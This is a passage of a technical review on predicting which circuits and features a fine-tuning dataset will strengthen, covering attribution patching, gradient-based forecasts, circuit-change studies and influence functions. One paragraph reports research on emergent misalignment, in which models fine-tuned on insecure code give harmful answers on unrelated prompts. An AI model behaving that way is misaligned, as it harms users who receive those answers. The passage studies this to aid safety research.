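# Predicting which internal mechanisms a fine-tuning dataset will strengthen

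## What a forecast of internal change has to predict

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller dataset chosen for some purpose, such as answering medical questions or refusing dangerous requests. It changes the model's weights, the millions or billions of stored numbers that determine how the model turns a text into a prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers usually judge the outcome from the model's answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, can also compare the model's internal parts before and after fine-tuning. Both methods give results only after the team has paid for the training.

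Suppose a team has a base model and 10,000 question-and-answer pairs, and wants to know before training what the data will strengthen inside the model. The data might strengthen a mechanism that copies names from the prompt, or one that detects whether a user would like to hear agreement, and the team may want only the first. If the team could predict this reliably, it could change the data before training. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) pose nearly the same question for tasks with short, fixed answers. They ask which parts of the model will be responsible for the task after fine-tuning, given the dataset and the weights before fine-tuning.

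### What training moves

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, represents each token of a text as a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (or feed-forward) layer transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. The numbers these parts compute for a particular text are called activations, and they differ from text to text, whereas the model's weights change only in training. A component is a single attention head, MLP layer or weight matrix.

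Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers. The loss for each example is the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the answer's tokens, and the optimiser changes the weights in small steps that lower this loss. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, with both measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. A DPO run can therefore reduce its loss while lowering the probability of both answers, if the rejected answer's probability falls further. Because a DPO dataset's effects depend on the differences within its pairs, a forecast based only on the preferred answers can be misleading.

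Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts which parameters change, and teams use it with either kind of training. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that the model uses W + sBA, where s is a constant. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536.

Few mechanisms belong to a single component. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, describe circuits as small subgraphs of the network that implement specific behaviours: a set of components, with the connections between them, that carries out a mechanism on a given task. A feature is a different sort of unit, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network. In the notation of Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are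 Good for Steering*, its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer vector

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),

in which most entries are zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original as

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of a is how strongly that feature is active on the text.

### Activation patching and attribution patching

To find out whether a component matters for a behaviour, researchers change its activation and watch the output. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives a standard example. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The corrupted prompt has "Mary" in place of the second "John", which makes "John" the right continuation. The metric is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". In activation patching, the researcher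 runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations, then runs the corrupted prompt again with one activation overwritten by its value from the clean run. If the metric moves back towards "Mary", that activation contains information that decides the answer.

Each activation needs its own run of the model, and there are a great many. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate from calculus. Let P be the metric, x the activation on the corrupted prompt and x′ the same activation on the clean prompt. Then

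P(x′) − P(x) ≈ (x′ − x) · ∂P/∂x,

with the gradient taken on the corrupted run. Two forward passes supply every x and x′, and one backward pass supplies every gradient. For each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a model of 1.6 billion parameters, Nanda puts the speed-up at about 30,000 times.

The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation. Nanda found that it worked decently for small activations, such as the output of one head, and badly for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. Kramár and colleagues, who patch in the opposite direction (corrupted values into the clean run), identify two ways it can miss components that matter. First, an attention weight may be close to its maximum, so the local gradient is nearly zero even though the full swap would move the attention elsewhere. Second, a component's direct effect on the output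 may almost cancel its effect through later layers, so a small error in estimating either effect is large relative to their sum. They recommend using the estimate as a filter and checking the top candidates with real patching.

The loss of accuracy seems to vary a good deal. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimated effects of connections between components with their true effects and found a weak correlation (R² = 0.27), with the estimates about twice as large on average. But in *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) benchmarked methods of locating circuits and found that attribution methods were among the best, together with methods that learn which connections to keep. The estimates seem more useful for picking out candidates than for measuring the effect of any one of them.

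Zhang and colleagues review evidence that different corrupted prompts for the same task lead to different circuits. A comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning therefore has to use the same prompt pairs both times, or part of the apparent change may come from the prompts.

### Three measures of strengthening, and why they disagree

Training strengthens a mechanism if a stated measure of that mechanism is higher at the end of training than at the start. Researchers use three such measures.

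A functional score measures how well a component does its job on inputs designed to test it. For induction heads, which copy repeated sequences, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) used a prefix-matching score. This is the average share of a head's attention, on random synthetic text, that falls on the token an ideal copying head would attend to. A causal effect is the change in the output when researchers patch or remove the component. An activation measure records how strongly a unit is active on relevant text. For single neurons and SAE features, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) proposes the average or peak activation on trigger inputs.

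A high functional score does not guarantee a causal effect. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters on tasks with ten worked examples in the prompt. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples illustrate. Because the two groups overlap somewhat in behaviour, they removed the top induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads. In models above one billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing induction heads hurt accuracy badly. An earlier study, *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), found a similar mismatch in GPT-J, where only three of the ten heads with the largest causal effect also had high prefix-matching scores.

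The measures can also move in opposite directions during training. Yin and Steinhardt followed heads that began as induction heads and later became function vector heads. Such a head's induction score rises early, then declines while its causal score on the example-based tasks rises. A forecast that the head will strengthen over that later period would therefore be right by one measure and wrong by the other. The causal measure also depends on the chosen outcome. When the outcome was how much a long context lowers the model's loss, rather than task accuracy, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters.

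A feature's activation is an even weaker guide to its effect on the output. Arad and colleagues gave SAE features in Google's Gemma 2 models two scores. The input score measures whether the tokens that activate a feature match the tokens its direction favours, and the output score measures whether amplifying the feature makes those favoured tokens more likely in the output. Features rarely scored high on both. One feature, active on the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero, and amplifying it either did nothing or produced a string of repeated words. Another, for "hair", had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair. If fine-tuning made the "primary" feature twice as active, the model's answers might hardly change.

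Causal effect is also hard to measure usefully when a model cannot yet do the task, which is when fine-tuning is most useful. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tracked circuits across the pre-training of OLMo-2-1B, an open model. For most of that run, the model's accuracy on several tasks was near chance, so removing components could do little measurable damage. In the last phase, accuracy rose from 38 to 98 per cent on a colour-copying task and from 2 to 37 per cent on addition. Similarly, if a team fine-tunes a model on a task it cannot yet do, the causal effect measured beforehand is close to zero for every component, whatever the components are computing.

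A component's score may also change because fine-tuning rearranged the circuit. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found that ordinary SFT with LoRA left circuits about half the size of those in the untouched model. Some connections can have a larger effect because others have dropped out, even if the mechanism as a whole is no stronger. A forecast that a dataset "will strengthen the copying mechanism" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure, the test inputs and the unit of analysis.

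### Explaining, steering and forecasting

To explain a change, a researcher starts with a trained model, finds that an attention head has become stronger, and identifies the examples responsible. To steer the change, the researcher removes those examples or adds more like them, trains again, and checks whether the head changed as intended. To forecast a change, the researcher states what a training run will do before it happens.

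Explaining and steering a mechanism's growth is different from forecasting it. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen and colleagues estimated which pre-training examples drove particular heads in small Pythia models, then deleted or duplicated up to a tenth of the examples and trained again. The heads formed later or sooner, while random edits of the same size had little effect, which is good evidence that the examples matter. But the estimates came from the stretch of training in which each head emerges, which the researchers found by monitoring the head's score over a run. They did not state in advance which heads would grow when an untouched model was trained on a new dataset.

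A ranking of examples also does not determine the net effect of a dataset. If 100 of the team's 10,000 examples each raised a mechanism's strength by 1 unit, and the other 9,900 each lowered it by 0.02, the dataset as a whole would lower it by 98 units. The top 100 examples in the ranking would still all strengthen the mechanism, and deleting them would leave it weaker still, as the ranking implies.

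To count as a forecast, a prediction has to meet four conditions. The forecaster has to make it before the training run, add up the opposing effects across the whole dataset, and name both a mechanism and a way to measure it. Someone then has to train the model, take the same measurement and compare it with the prediction, however well derived the prediction is.

Some related work meets part of this standard. *TuneAhead* (2026) forecasts how well a fine-tuned model will perform from a short trial run, using measurements such as the slope of the loss and the agreement between successive gradients. This helps a team decide whether to spend money on training, but a performance forecast doesn't identify which mechanisms will change, because two datasets could produce the same score through different internal changes.

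### The first-order forecast

The simplest forecast of internal change needs only a gradient and a sum. Let m be the strength of a mechanism, by any measure that varies smoothly with the weights θ. For a small change in the weights, Δθ,

Δm ≈ ∇m · Δθ.

One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, on examples with losses L₁ to Lₙ, changes the weights by

Δθ = −η (∇L₁ + … + ∇Lₙ).

Putting the second line into the first gives

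Δm ≈ −η (∇m · ∇L₁ + … + ∇m · ∇Lₙ).

An example strengthens the mechanism when its term ∇m · ∇Lᵢ is negative, that is, when the weight change that lowers the loss on the example also raises m. *GRACE* (2026) derives the same expression with a target loss in place of m and uses a normalised form of it to select training data. The formula holds for SFT and also for DPO, where Lᵢ is the loss on one preference pair. It gives each example a score and the dataset a total. This makes it the starting point for training data attribution, which estimates how much each example contributes to a model's behaviour. Influence functions add a correction for the curvature of the loss.

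Attribution patching and this forecast are both linear estimates, but attribution patching estimates the effect of changing an activation with the weights fixed, while the forecast estimates the effect of changing the weights. If m is itself an attribution score, the forecast combines both estimates, because ∇m is then the gradient of an expression that already contains a gradient.

The gradient approximation is very accurate for a single small step. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) compared the gradient estimate with the exact one-step change in a loss at successive checkpoints and found a squared correlation of about 1. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) changed one layer of Qwen3-4B-Instruct for each of 100 factual prompts and compared predicted with actual changes in the target token's score. Predictions closely matched the actual changes up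 to a step size of 0.01 but broke down for very large updates. Both tests measured outputs rather than internal mechanisms, so they support the approximation itself more than its use in predicting how mechanisms change.

The Δθ in the formula also has to be the change that the training method makes. Adam, the most common optimiser, rescales each weight's gradient, and its first step depends on little more than the gradients' signs. LoRA restricts the direction of the weight change. *ReGRA* (2026) shows that when an adapter's matrix B starts at zero, the first plain gradient step changes the weights by the ordinary gradient projected onto the few directions in A, so the rest of the gradient has no effect on that step. The same data can therefore have different first-order forecasts under full fine-tuning and under LoRA.

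Forecasts over many steps have a different problem, which a small example shows. Suppose the second of two heads uses the output of the first, and their strengths are a and b, so the mechanism's strength is m = a × b. Initially, a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, so m = 0.10. Each training step adds 0.1 to both a and b. The derivative of m is b with respect to a and a with respect to b, so the forecast gain per step is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.07.

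| Steps | a | b | True m | Linear forecast | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

After ten steps, the linear forecast gets the direction of the change right but underestimates its size. Strengthening either head increases the effect of strengthening the other, but the forecast calculates each effect as if the other head were still at its starting strength. The shortfall is exactly the product of the two changes, so it grows with the square of the number of steps.

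Errors in the forecast sizes of mechanisms can also lead to the wrong ranking. For example, a mechanism that consists of a single head, starts at 0.10 and gains 0.08 per step will reach 0.90 after ten steps, exactly as the linear forecast predicts. The linear forecast for the pair is 0.80, so a team would expect the single head to end up stronger, but the pair actually reaches 1.80. The worst case is a mechanism that does not exist yet. If a and b are both zero, the gradient of m is zero, so the forecast stays at zero for any number of steps, even though ten steps of 0.1 in each would bring m to 1.0.

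*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) shows similar growth outside toy arithmetic, by deriving how the weights of a simplified transformer grow early in training. For two sets of weights, the leading term is zero for the first two steps, has a coefficient of 2 at the third step and 870 at the tenth, and eventually grows as the fourth power of the number of steps. Those weights start at or near zero, so the result applies to fine-tuning mainly where the data require something the model lacks.

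Real fine-tuning can also change a model less than a linear forecast predicts. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested a first-step forecast on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and that the same code presented as teaching material mostly does not. Nadaf took the direction of the first Adam step on each dataset and computed how far it would move a margin, the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one, on 75 groups of unrelated prompts. Over 375 training steps, the forecast correlated with the actual movement of the margins at 0.77 to 0.80, which is strong for a calculation made before any training. But the slope of actual movement against forecast was the same at step 375 as at step 20, whereas it would have grown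 nearly twentyfold if the margins had moved linearly at a constant learning rate.

Nadaf's forecast targeted a behavioural margin rather than a mechanism, and the correlation is less informative than it looks. Across the groups of prompts, the forecasts for the insecure and the educational data correlated at 0.99. By Nadaf's own account, the forecast mostly predicts how easily each group's margin moves, regardless of the dataset. The first step on insecure code did push the margin slightly harder than the first step on educational code, by about 7 per cent of their shared baseline, but a first step on harmless chat was better aligned with the margin than either. After training, the models tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and those tuned on educational code 4.5 to 8.0 per cent, so the small difference at the first step did not carry through to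 behaviour. To expose this weakness, a test needs at least two datasets and a mechanism that they move by different amounts.

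## What happens to circuits during fine-tuning

The easiest forecast is that fine-tuning will strengthen whichever circuit the model already uses for the task, since a team needs only the base model and some test prompts to make it. Two studies from 2024 gave good reasons to believe this, but later work found larger changes, especially on tasks that the base model performed poorly on.

### Evidence that fine-tuning enhances existing circuits

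Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied entity tracking. The model is told which of seven objects is in each of seven lettered boxes, and must then say what one box contains. They compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions: Vicuna-7B, trained on user conversations; Goat-7B, trained on arithmetic with LoRA; and FLoat-7B, trained on arithmetic without LoRA. Arithmetic training raised accuracy on the box task from 66 to 82 per cent, although the two have no obvious connection.

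The researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. To test it, they replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with that head's average output. The circuit alone scored 66 per cent accuracy, the same as the full model. In the fine-tuned models, the same 72 heads alone reached 97 per cent of the full model's accuracy in Vicuna-7B, 89 per cent in Goat-7B and 88 per cent in FLoat-7B. Random sets of 72 heads scored about zero.

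The heads also kept their roles. Some detect the position of the right object in the prompt, others pass that position on, and a third group uses it to fetch the object. When the researchers copied the outputs of the fetching heads from Goat-7B into Llama-7B on the same prompt, Llama-7B's accuracy rose to Goat-7B's level. They concluded that fine-tuning had enhanced an existing mechanism.

This is weaker support for the easy forecast than it seems from the percentages, because most of the accuracy that the 72 heads reproduce in Goat-7B was there before training. The original circuit alone accounts for 7 of the 16 points that Goat-7B gained. When Prakash and colleagues searched Goat-7B afresh, they found a circuit of 175 heads, which included 54 of the original 72 entries. The new circuit may be larger partly because they began with 200 candidate heads in Goat-7B and only 90 in Llama-7B. The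 additional heads may also have been useful before fine-tuning, since Goat-7B's circuit scored 77 per cent when run alone in the original Llama-7B, which is better than the full Llama-7B. The researchers suspect that the full model does worse because some heads outside the circuit make the right answer less likely.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, reached a similar conclusion with small models whose abilities they controlled. In one experiment, they trained a model to count letters, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned it to count b. In some fine-tuning datasets, every string had one more b than a, so the model could answer by counting a and adding one. Models with little earlier practice at counting b learned this shortcut. The researchers call such a small addition to an existing ability a wrapper.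 After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a.

They also trained small story-writing models to stop producing plot twists, then trained them on twists again. One model started this retraining with twists in 12 per cent of its stories and reached 81 per cent after 300 steps. A control model that had never seen twists in pre-training also started at 12 per cent but took 3,000 steps to reach 81 per cent, so the first model had evidently kept the ability despite the training meant to remove it.

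Fine-tuning did damage the old ability when the learning rate was a tenth of the pre-training rate, rather than a hundredth, and the ability was only loosely relevant to the new task. To make a forecast, a team therefore needs to know the learning rate as well as the dataset, and it has to allow for shortcuts in the data that it never intended to teach.

### Tasks that the base model does badly

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) objected in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that earlier studies had mostly used tasks the models already did well, or general training data. They chose five kinds of mathematical problem, including addition, number sequences and least common multiples. On the main versions of these tasks, Pythia-1.4B started with 16 to 40 per cent accuracy, and LoRA training at rank 32 raised this to between 80 and 99 per cent.

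To find circuits, they used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). An edge is a connection between two components, which circuit researchers call nodes. To reduce the errors that near-zero gradients cause in ordinary attribution patching, EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the clean and the corrupted activation:

score = | (e_corr − e_clean) · (1/m) Σ ∇L(e_k) |

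Here e_clean and e_corr are the edge's activations on the two prompts, e_k is a point between them, L is the loss, and m is the number of points, which was five. For addition and subtraction problems, the corrupted prompt had a different operation. The researchers kept the top 5 per cent of edges as the circuit and repeated the search at successive checkpoints, using problems held out from fine-tuning.

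Across checkpoints, the share of edges that changed was two to three times the share of nodes that did. The changes shrank as accuracy levelled off, and most of the changed edges were in the middle layers. The pattern was the same with full fine-tuning, with two other adapter methods, and in two larger models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B.

Some of the gap between nodes and edges follows from the definitions. A node belongs to the circuit as long as any of its edges does. If a head has 20 edges in the circuit and training replaces ten of them, half of the original edges are gone but the list of nodes is the same. The result is still useful for forecasting, because a forecast could include nearly all the right components and be wrong about how they connect.

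To check whether a circuit is meaningful when the model gets most answers wrong, Wang and colleagues compared each circuit's output with the full model's. Before training, the match was 77.5 per cent for addition and subtraction and above 80 per cent for the other main tasks. A circuit can match the model closely by reproducing its wrong answers. The starting circuit therefore shows how the model currently produces its answers, which may have little to do with how it will produce correct ones.

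The team then used the circuits to improve training. Their method, CircuitLoRA, compares the circuits before and after an ordinary fine-tuning run and picks the five layers whose edges changed most. A second run gives those layers a higher LoRA rank, for example 32 instead of 8. The gain over standard LoRA with a similar number of parameters averaged 2.46 percentage points and ranged from zero on one addition and subtraction task to 8.8 points on sequences. Choosing five layers at random scored 81.7 per cent on sequences, compared with 92.2 for CircuitLoRA. On most tasks the chosen layers also had a higher learning rate, so the comparison with standard LoRA doesn't isolate the effect of rank.

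CircuitLoRA uses an analysis of one fine-tuning run to guide the next, so it is not a forecast. In an experiment closer to forecasting, the researchers chose layers for two-step problems, such as (61 − 45) × 45, by merging the circuits for addition and subtraction with those for multiplication and division. This gave 65.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.2 per cent using the two-step task's own circuit and 62.3 per cent using random layers. The changes caused by training on simple tasks may therefore help predict the changes caused by training on a task that combines them, although a single task pair is weak evidence.

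### Following a circuit through a training run

Some teams already rely on the easy forecast when they locate the circuit for a task, freeze the rest of the model, and fine-tune only the circuit. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes sense by tracking circuits through SFT in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. (Some of these researchers also worked on the forecasting method in *Beyond Static Interpretability*.) In most runs, they trained on a target task together with OpenBookQA, a set of science questions included to preserve the model's other abilities. They treated each weight matrix as a component and took measurements 20 times per epoch for ten epochs.

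Their first metric, circuit distance, adds up how much the effect of every connection has changed:

CD = Σ | I_after(i→j) − I_before(i→j) |

I(i→j) measures how much the model's output changes when the researchers patch the connection from component i to component j. They scale the total so they can compare tasks.

The second metric, circuit stability, is about whether different examples of a task give the same circuit. The researchers draw two random subsets, each a fifth of the task's data, and measure every connection's effect on each. They rank the connections by effect and compute the correlation between the two rankings. A value near 1 means that both subsets give nearly the same order. Together, the two metrics give four combinations:

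| Circuit distance | Circuit stability | Interpretation in *Navigating by Old Maps* |
|---|---|---|
| Large | High | The mechanism is well established but has moved to other components |
| Small | Low | The same components are in use, but what they compute is still changing |
| Large | Low | The mechanism is moving and what it computes is still changing |
| Small | High | The mechanism is well established and has stayed where it was |

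These interpretations go somewhat beyond the measurements. For instance, low stability could also mean that different examples of the task use different circuits.

Attention components generally moved more than MLP components. When the task was to continue repeated sequences, attention moved by 1.65 and MLPs by 0.84 (in units of 0.00001). On FEVER, a set of factual statements, they moved by 1.15 and 0.46. The researchers link this to earlier evidence that attention handles skills, such as copying, while MLP layers store facts.

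Circuits moved even when the model was already good at the task. Mistral-7B began with over 85 per cent accuracy on a pronoun task, yet the distance was 0.89 for attention and 0.95 for MLPs, with MLPs moving slightly more in this case. When the researchers trained the model on 500 examples it had already answered correctly, the circuit moved about as far, but accuracy fell by 2.7 points. In the same test on two other tasks, accuracy fell by 6 to 7 points. Some of this movement may therefore be damage rather than harmless rearrangement.

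Several factors affected the results:

- **Starting accuracy.** Attention distance was 0.89 to 1.12 on three tasks that began above 70 per cent accuracy, and 1.35 to 1.89 on three that began below 40 per cent.
- **Other tasks in the training data.** Attention distance rose from 1.43 when the model trained on the target task alone to 1.85 when it trained on ten others as well.
- **Conflict between tasks.** As the share of components with conflicting roles rose from about 6 to 16 per cent, attention distance rose from 1.44 to 1.67 and attention stability fell from 0.58 to 0.47.
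- **Dataset size.** Going from 500 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the distance, but raised attention stability from 0.55 to 0.70.

If these results hold up, a team needs to know three things to predict how fine-tuning will change a model's circuits: what is in the target dataset, what else is in the training mix, and how well the model already does the task.

The study's main weakness is that it gives no noise level for circuit distance. Measuring the same unchanged model twice with different examples would give a nonzero distance, because the metric sums absolute differences and random errors cannot cancel. Attention was also less stable than MLPs, which suggests its measurements were noisier. That noise could explain part of the apparent difference in movement between attention and MLPs.

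The practical test doesn't depend on the distance metric. On arithmetic, training only the 800 components in the starting circuit worked no better than training 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLPs. The researchers then ran ordinary SFT, found the resulting circuit, and used it to choose which components to train in a new run. Accuracy improved on both the target task and OpenBookQA. An accurate forecast of that circuit would therefore be useful, but this experiment had to fine-tune the model first to find it.

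### Changes in features

Circuits describe which parts of a model matter for a task, but fine-tuning can also change what the activations contain. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks: logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. It compared activations before and after training at layers 7, 13 and 22 of 26, directly and through sparse autoencoders trained on the original model.

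The direct comparison showed little change. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, stayed at or above 0.96 everywhere. When the comparison used SAE features, similarity at layer 22 fell to 0.56 for logical inference and 0.71 for mathematics. The two results are compatible because a cosine of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees, and a shift of that size can push many features above or below their activation thresholds.

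The feature result is hard to interpret because Chopra does not test whether a random shift of the same size would change the features just as much. The autoencoders may also describe the fine-tuned model's activations less accurately than the original model's, which would lower the similarity even if the underlying concepts had changed little.

Chopra also looked at which features switched on or off along the main directions of change. Many had no clear connection to the task. After training on logical inference, for example, four of the only ten features he examined at layer 22 were for computer code. He also reports that refusal training, unlike the other tasks, affected early layers most, with 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the method selects ten features for each unusual direction, so this compares three directions with one. The more useful finding for forecasting is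 that a dataset's subject may be a poor guide to the features it changes.

### Whether "enhance" and "migrate" conflict

The three circuit studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the answer:

| Study | Starting accuracy | What the researchers compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | 66% | Attention heads | The original heads reach 88–97% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy |
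| Wang and colleagues | 10–47% across all task versions | Components and connections | Connections change two to three times as much as components |
| *Navigating by Old Maps* | From below 40% to above 85% | Effects of connections between weight matrices | Circuits move on every task, usually more in attention |

Much of the disagreement comes from the measurements. The entity-tracking results can be read as enhancement, because the original heads account for most of Goat-7B's performance on the task. They can also be read as migration, because the circuits found separately in Llama-7B and Goat-7B share 54 of 193 distinct entries (28 per cent).

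Circuit distance also does not distinguish strengthening existing connections from shifting to new ones. Suppose three connections have effects of 0.2, 0.3 and 0. If training doubles the first two, to 0.4 and 0.6, it only strengthens existing connections, and the distance is 0.5. The distance is also 0.5 if training leaves the first unchanged, cuts the second to 0.05 and raises the third to 0.25, which is mostly a shift to a new connection. A large distance is therefore not evidence against strengthening.

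Starting accuracy probably explains some of the remaining variation in how much circuits change. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, circuits changed more on tasks the model initially did poorly on, which fits the contrast between entity tracking and Wang and colleagues' arithmetic. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

The words "enhance" and "migrate" conflict less than they seem to. Predicting "the same circuit, but stronger" looks like a reasonable default when the model already does the task fairly well and the forecast concerns whole components. It looks much worse for individual connections, or for a task the model is only beginning to learn. More elaborate methods should have to beat this default, since a method could score well just by naming components that were important before training and stayed important.

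### How measurement limits a forecast

The reliability of circuit measurements limits how closely a forecast can match them. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied how much circuits vary when researchers resample the test data, rephrase the prompts or change the settings. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and their tests included EAP-IG, the method that Wang and colleagues used. Small changes often produced very different circuits. Approximation was only part of the problem, because even exactly computed effects varied widely between prompts in GPT-2 small.

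Noise matters more for changes than for levels. Suppose researchers measure the effect of every connection before and after training. Two measurements of the same model correlate at 0.8, which is respectable, and the measurements before and after training correlate at 0.7. If the errors are independent and the effects are equally spread out both times, the share of variation in the measured change that is real is

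(0.8 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 0.33.

If real change accounts for only 33% of the variance in measured change, a perfect forecast of the real change would have a correlation of √0.33, or about 0.58, with the measured change. A correlation of 0.5 would therefore be very good, but we would need repeated measurements to know that.

Measured circuits still contain information. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the choices researchers make when finding a circuit and measured an instability score of 0.27 for the results, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. Better methods should also help. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) tested a newer method, CEAP, and found that its circuits were at least as stable as those from EAP-IG and about as faithful to the model. The same study found that different prompt templates activate distinct circuits, so some of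 the variation reflects differences between prompts rather than measurement error.

Several circuits may also be able to do the same job, a problem that more data would not remove. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that could complete sentences like the John and Mary example with every other connection set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1 per cent of the combined total. Both favoured the right name every time. Removing either one from the model reduced accuracy to about 46 per cent, when guessing between the two names would give 50 per cent.

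Earlier researchers had found backup heads, which take over when someone disables the main ones. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* instead describes alternative circuits that coexist during normal operation. It is less clear how much the intact model relies on each of them, because the search was designed to assemble subgraphs that work alone. Forecasting is difficult either way, because searches before and after training may return different circuits even if the model has barely changed, and a forecast may name a working circuit that the second search misses.

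A fair test would therefore run the circuit search several times on the unchanged model to measure the noise, then run the same search after training. It would also patch or remove the components in the forecast to see whether their effects changed as predicted, rather than only check whether they appear in one newly discovered circuit.

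## Influence functions on language models of up to 52 billion parameters

Comparing circuits before and after fine-tuning can reveal what changed, but not which training examples caused the change. Influence functions estimate each example's contribution. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to measure how far a single data point could shift an estimate, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. For some years, they took too much computation to use on large networks, and the largest model anyone had applied them to was an image model with 300 million parameters. Grosse, Bae and colleagues then scaled them up to a language model with 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses their approximation to compute its influence scores.

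### Deriving the formula from one reweighted example

Suppose training has found the weights θ* that minimise J(θ), the average loss over N training examples. Now add an example z with a small weight ε, so that the quantity to minimise becomes J(θ) + ε L(z, θ). The best weights shift to θ(ε). The gradient at a minimum is zero, so

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

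H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0,

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of J. Rearranging,

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

Let f be any quantity that depends smoothly on the weights. By the chain rule, the influence of z on f is

I_f(z) = −∇f(θ*) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

Multiplying by 1/N estimates the effect of adding one copy of the example, and multiplying by −1/N the effect of removing one. Grosse and colleagues used a prompt and a completion as their query, and set f to the log-probability of the completion given the prompt.

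A case with a known answer shows how accurate the estimate is. Suppose the model is a single number fitted to nine measurements with a mean of 10, and the loss is half the squared error. The best fit is the mean, and H is 1. For a tenth measurement of 20, the influence is 10, so the formula predicts a shift of 10/9, or about 1.11. Adding the measurement moves the mean to 11, a shift of 1. The formula overshoots slightly because it extrapolates a straight line from ε = 0.

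### What the inverse Hessian corrects for

The Hessian measures how quickly the average loss rises when the weights move away from their best values. One more example can't move the weights far in a direction where the loss rises steeply, because the rest of the training data hold them in place, but the same push moves them a long way in a flat direction. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian accounts for this by shrinking the steep directions relative to the flat ones. It also accounts for weights that can compensate for each other.

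This correction can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model has two weights, with curvature 100 for the first and 1 for the second, and f rises equally fast with either. Example A has a loss gradient of −10 on the first weight only, and example B has a gradient of −1 on the second weight only. A scores 10 and B scores 1 without the correction, which lowers A's score to 0.1 and leaves B's at 1. The earlier first-order forecast has a learning rate in place of H⁻¹, so it would rank A first. That ranking is right for one step of plain gradient descent but wrong for a model trained until its loss stops falling.

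### From the Hessian to EK-FAC

A model with p weights has a Hessian with p² entries, so a large network's Hessian is too big to store, let alone invert. Grosse and colleagues made the computation manageable in four steps.

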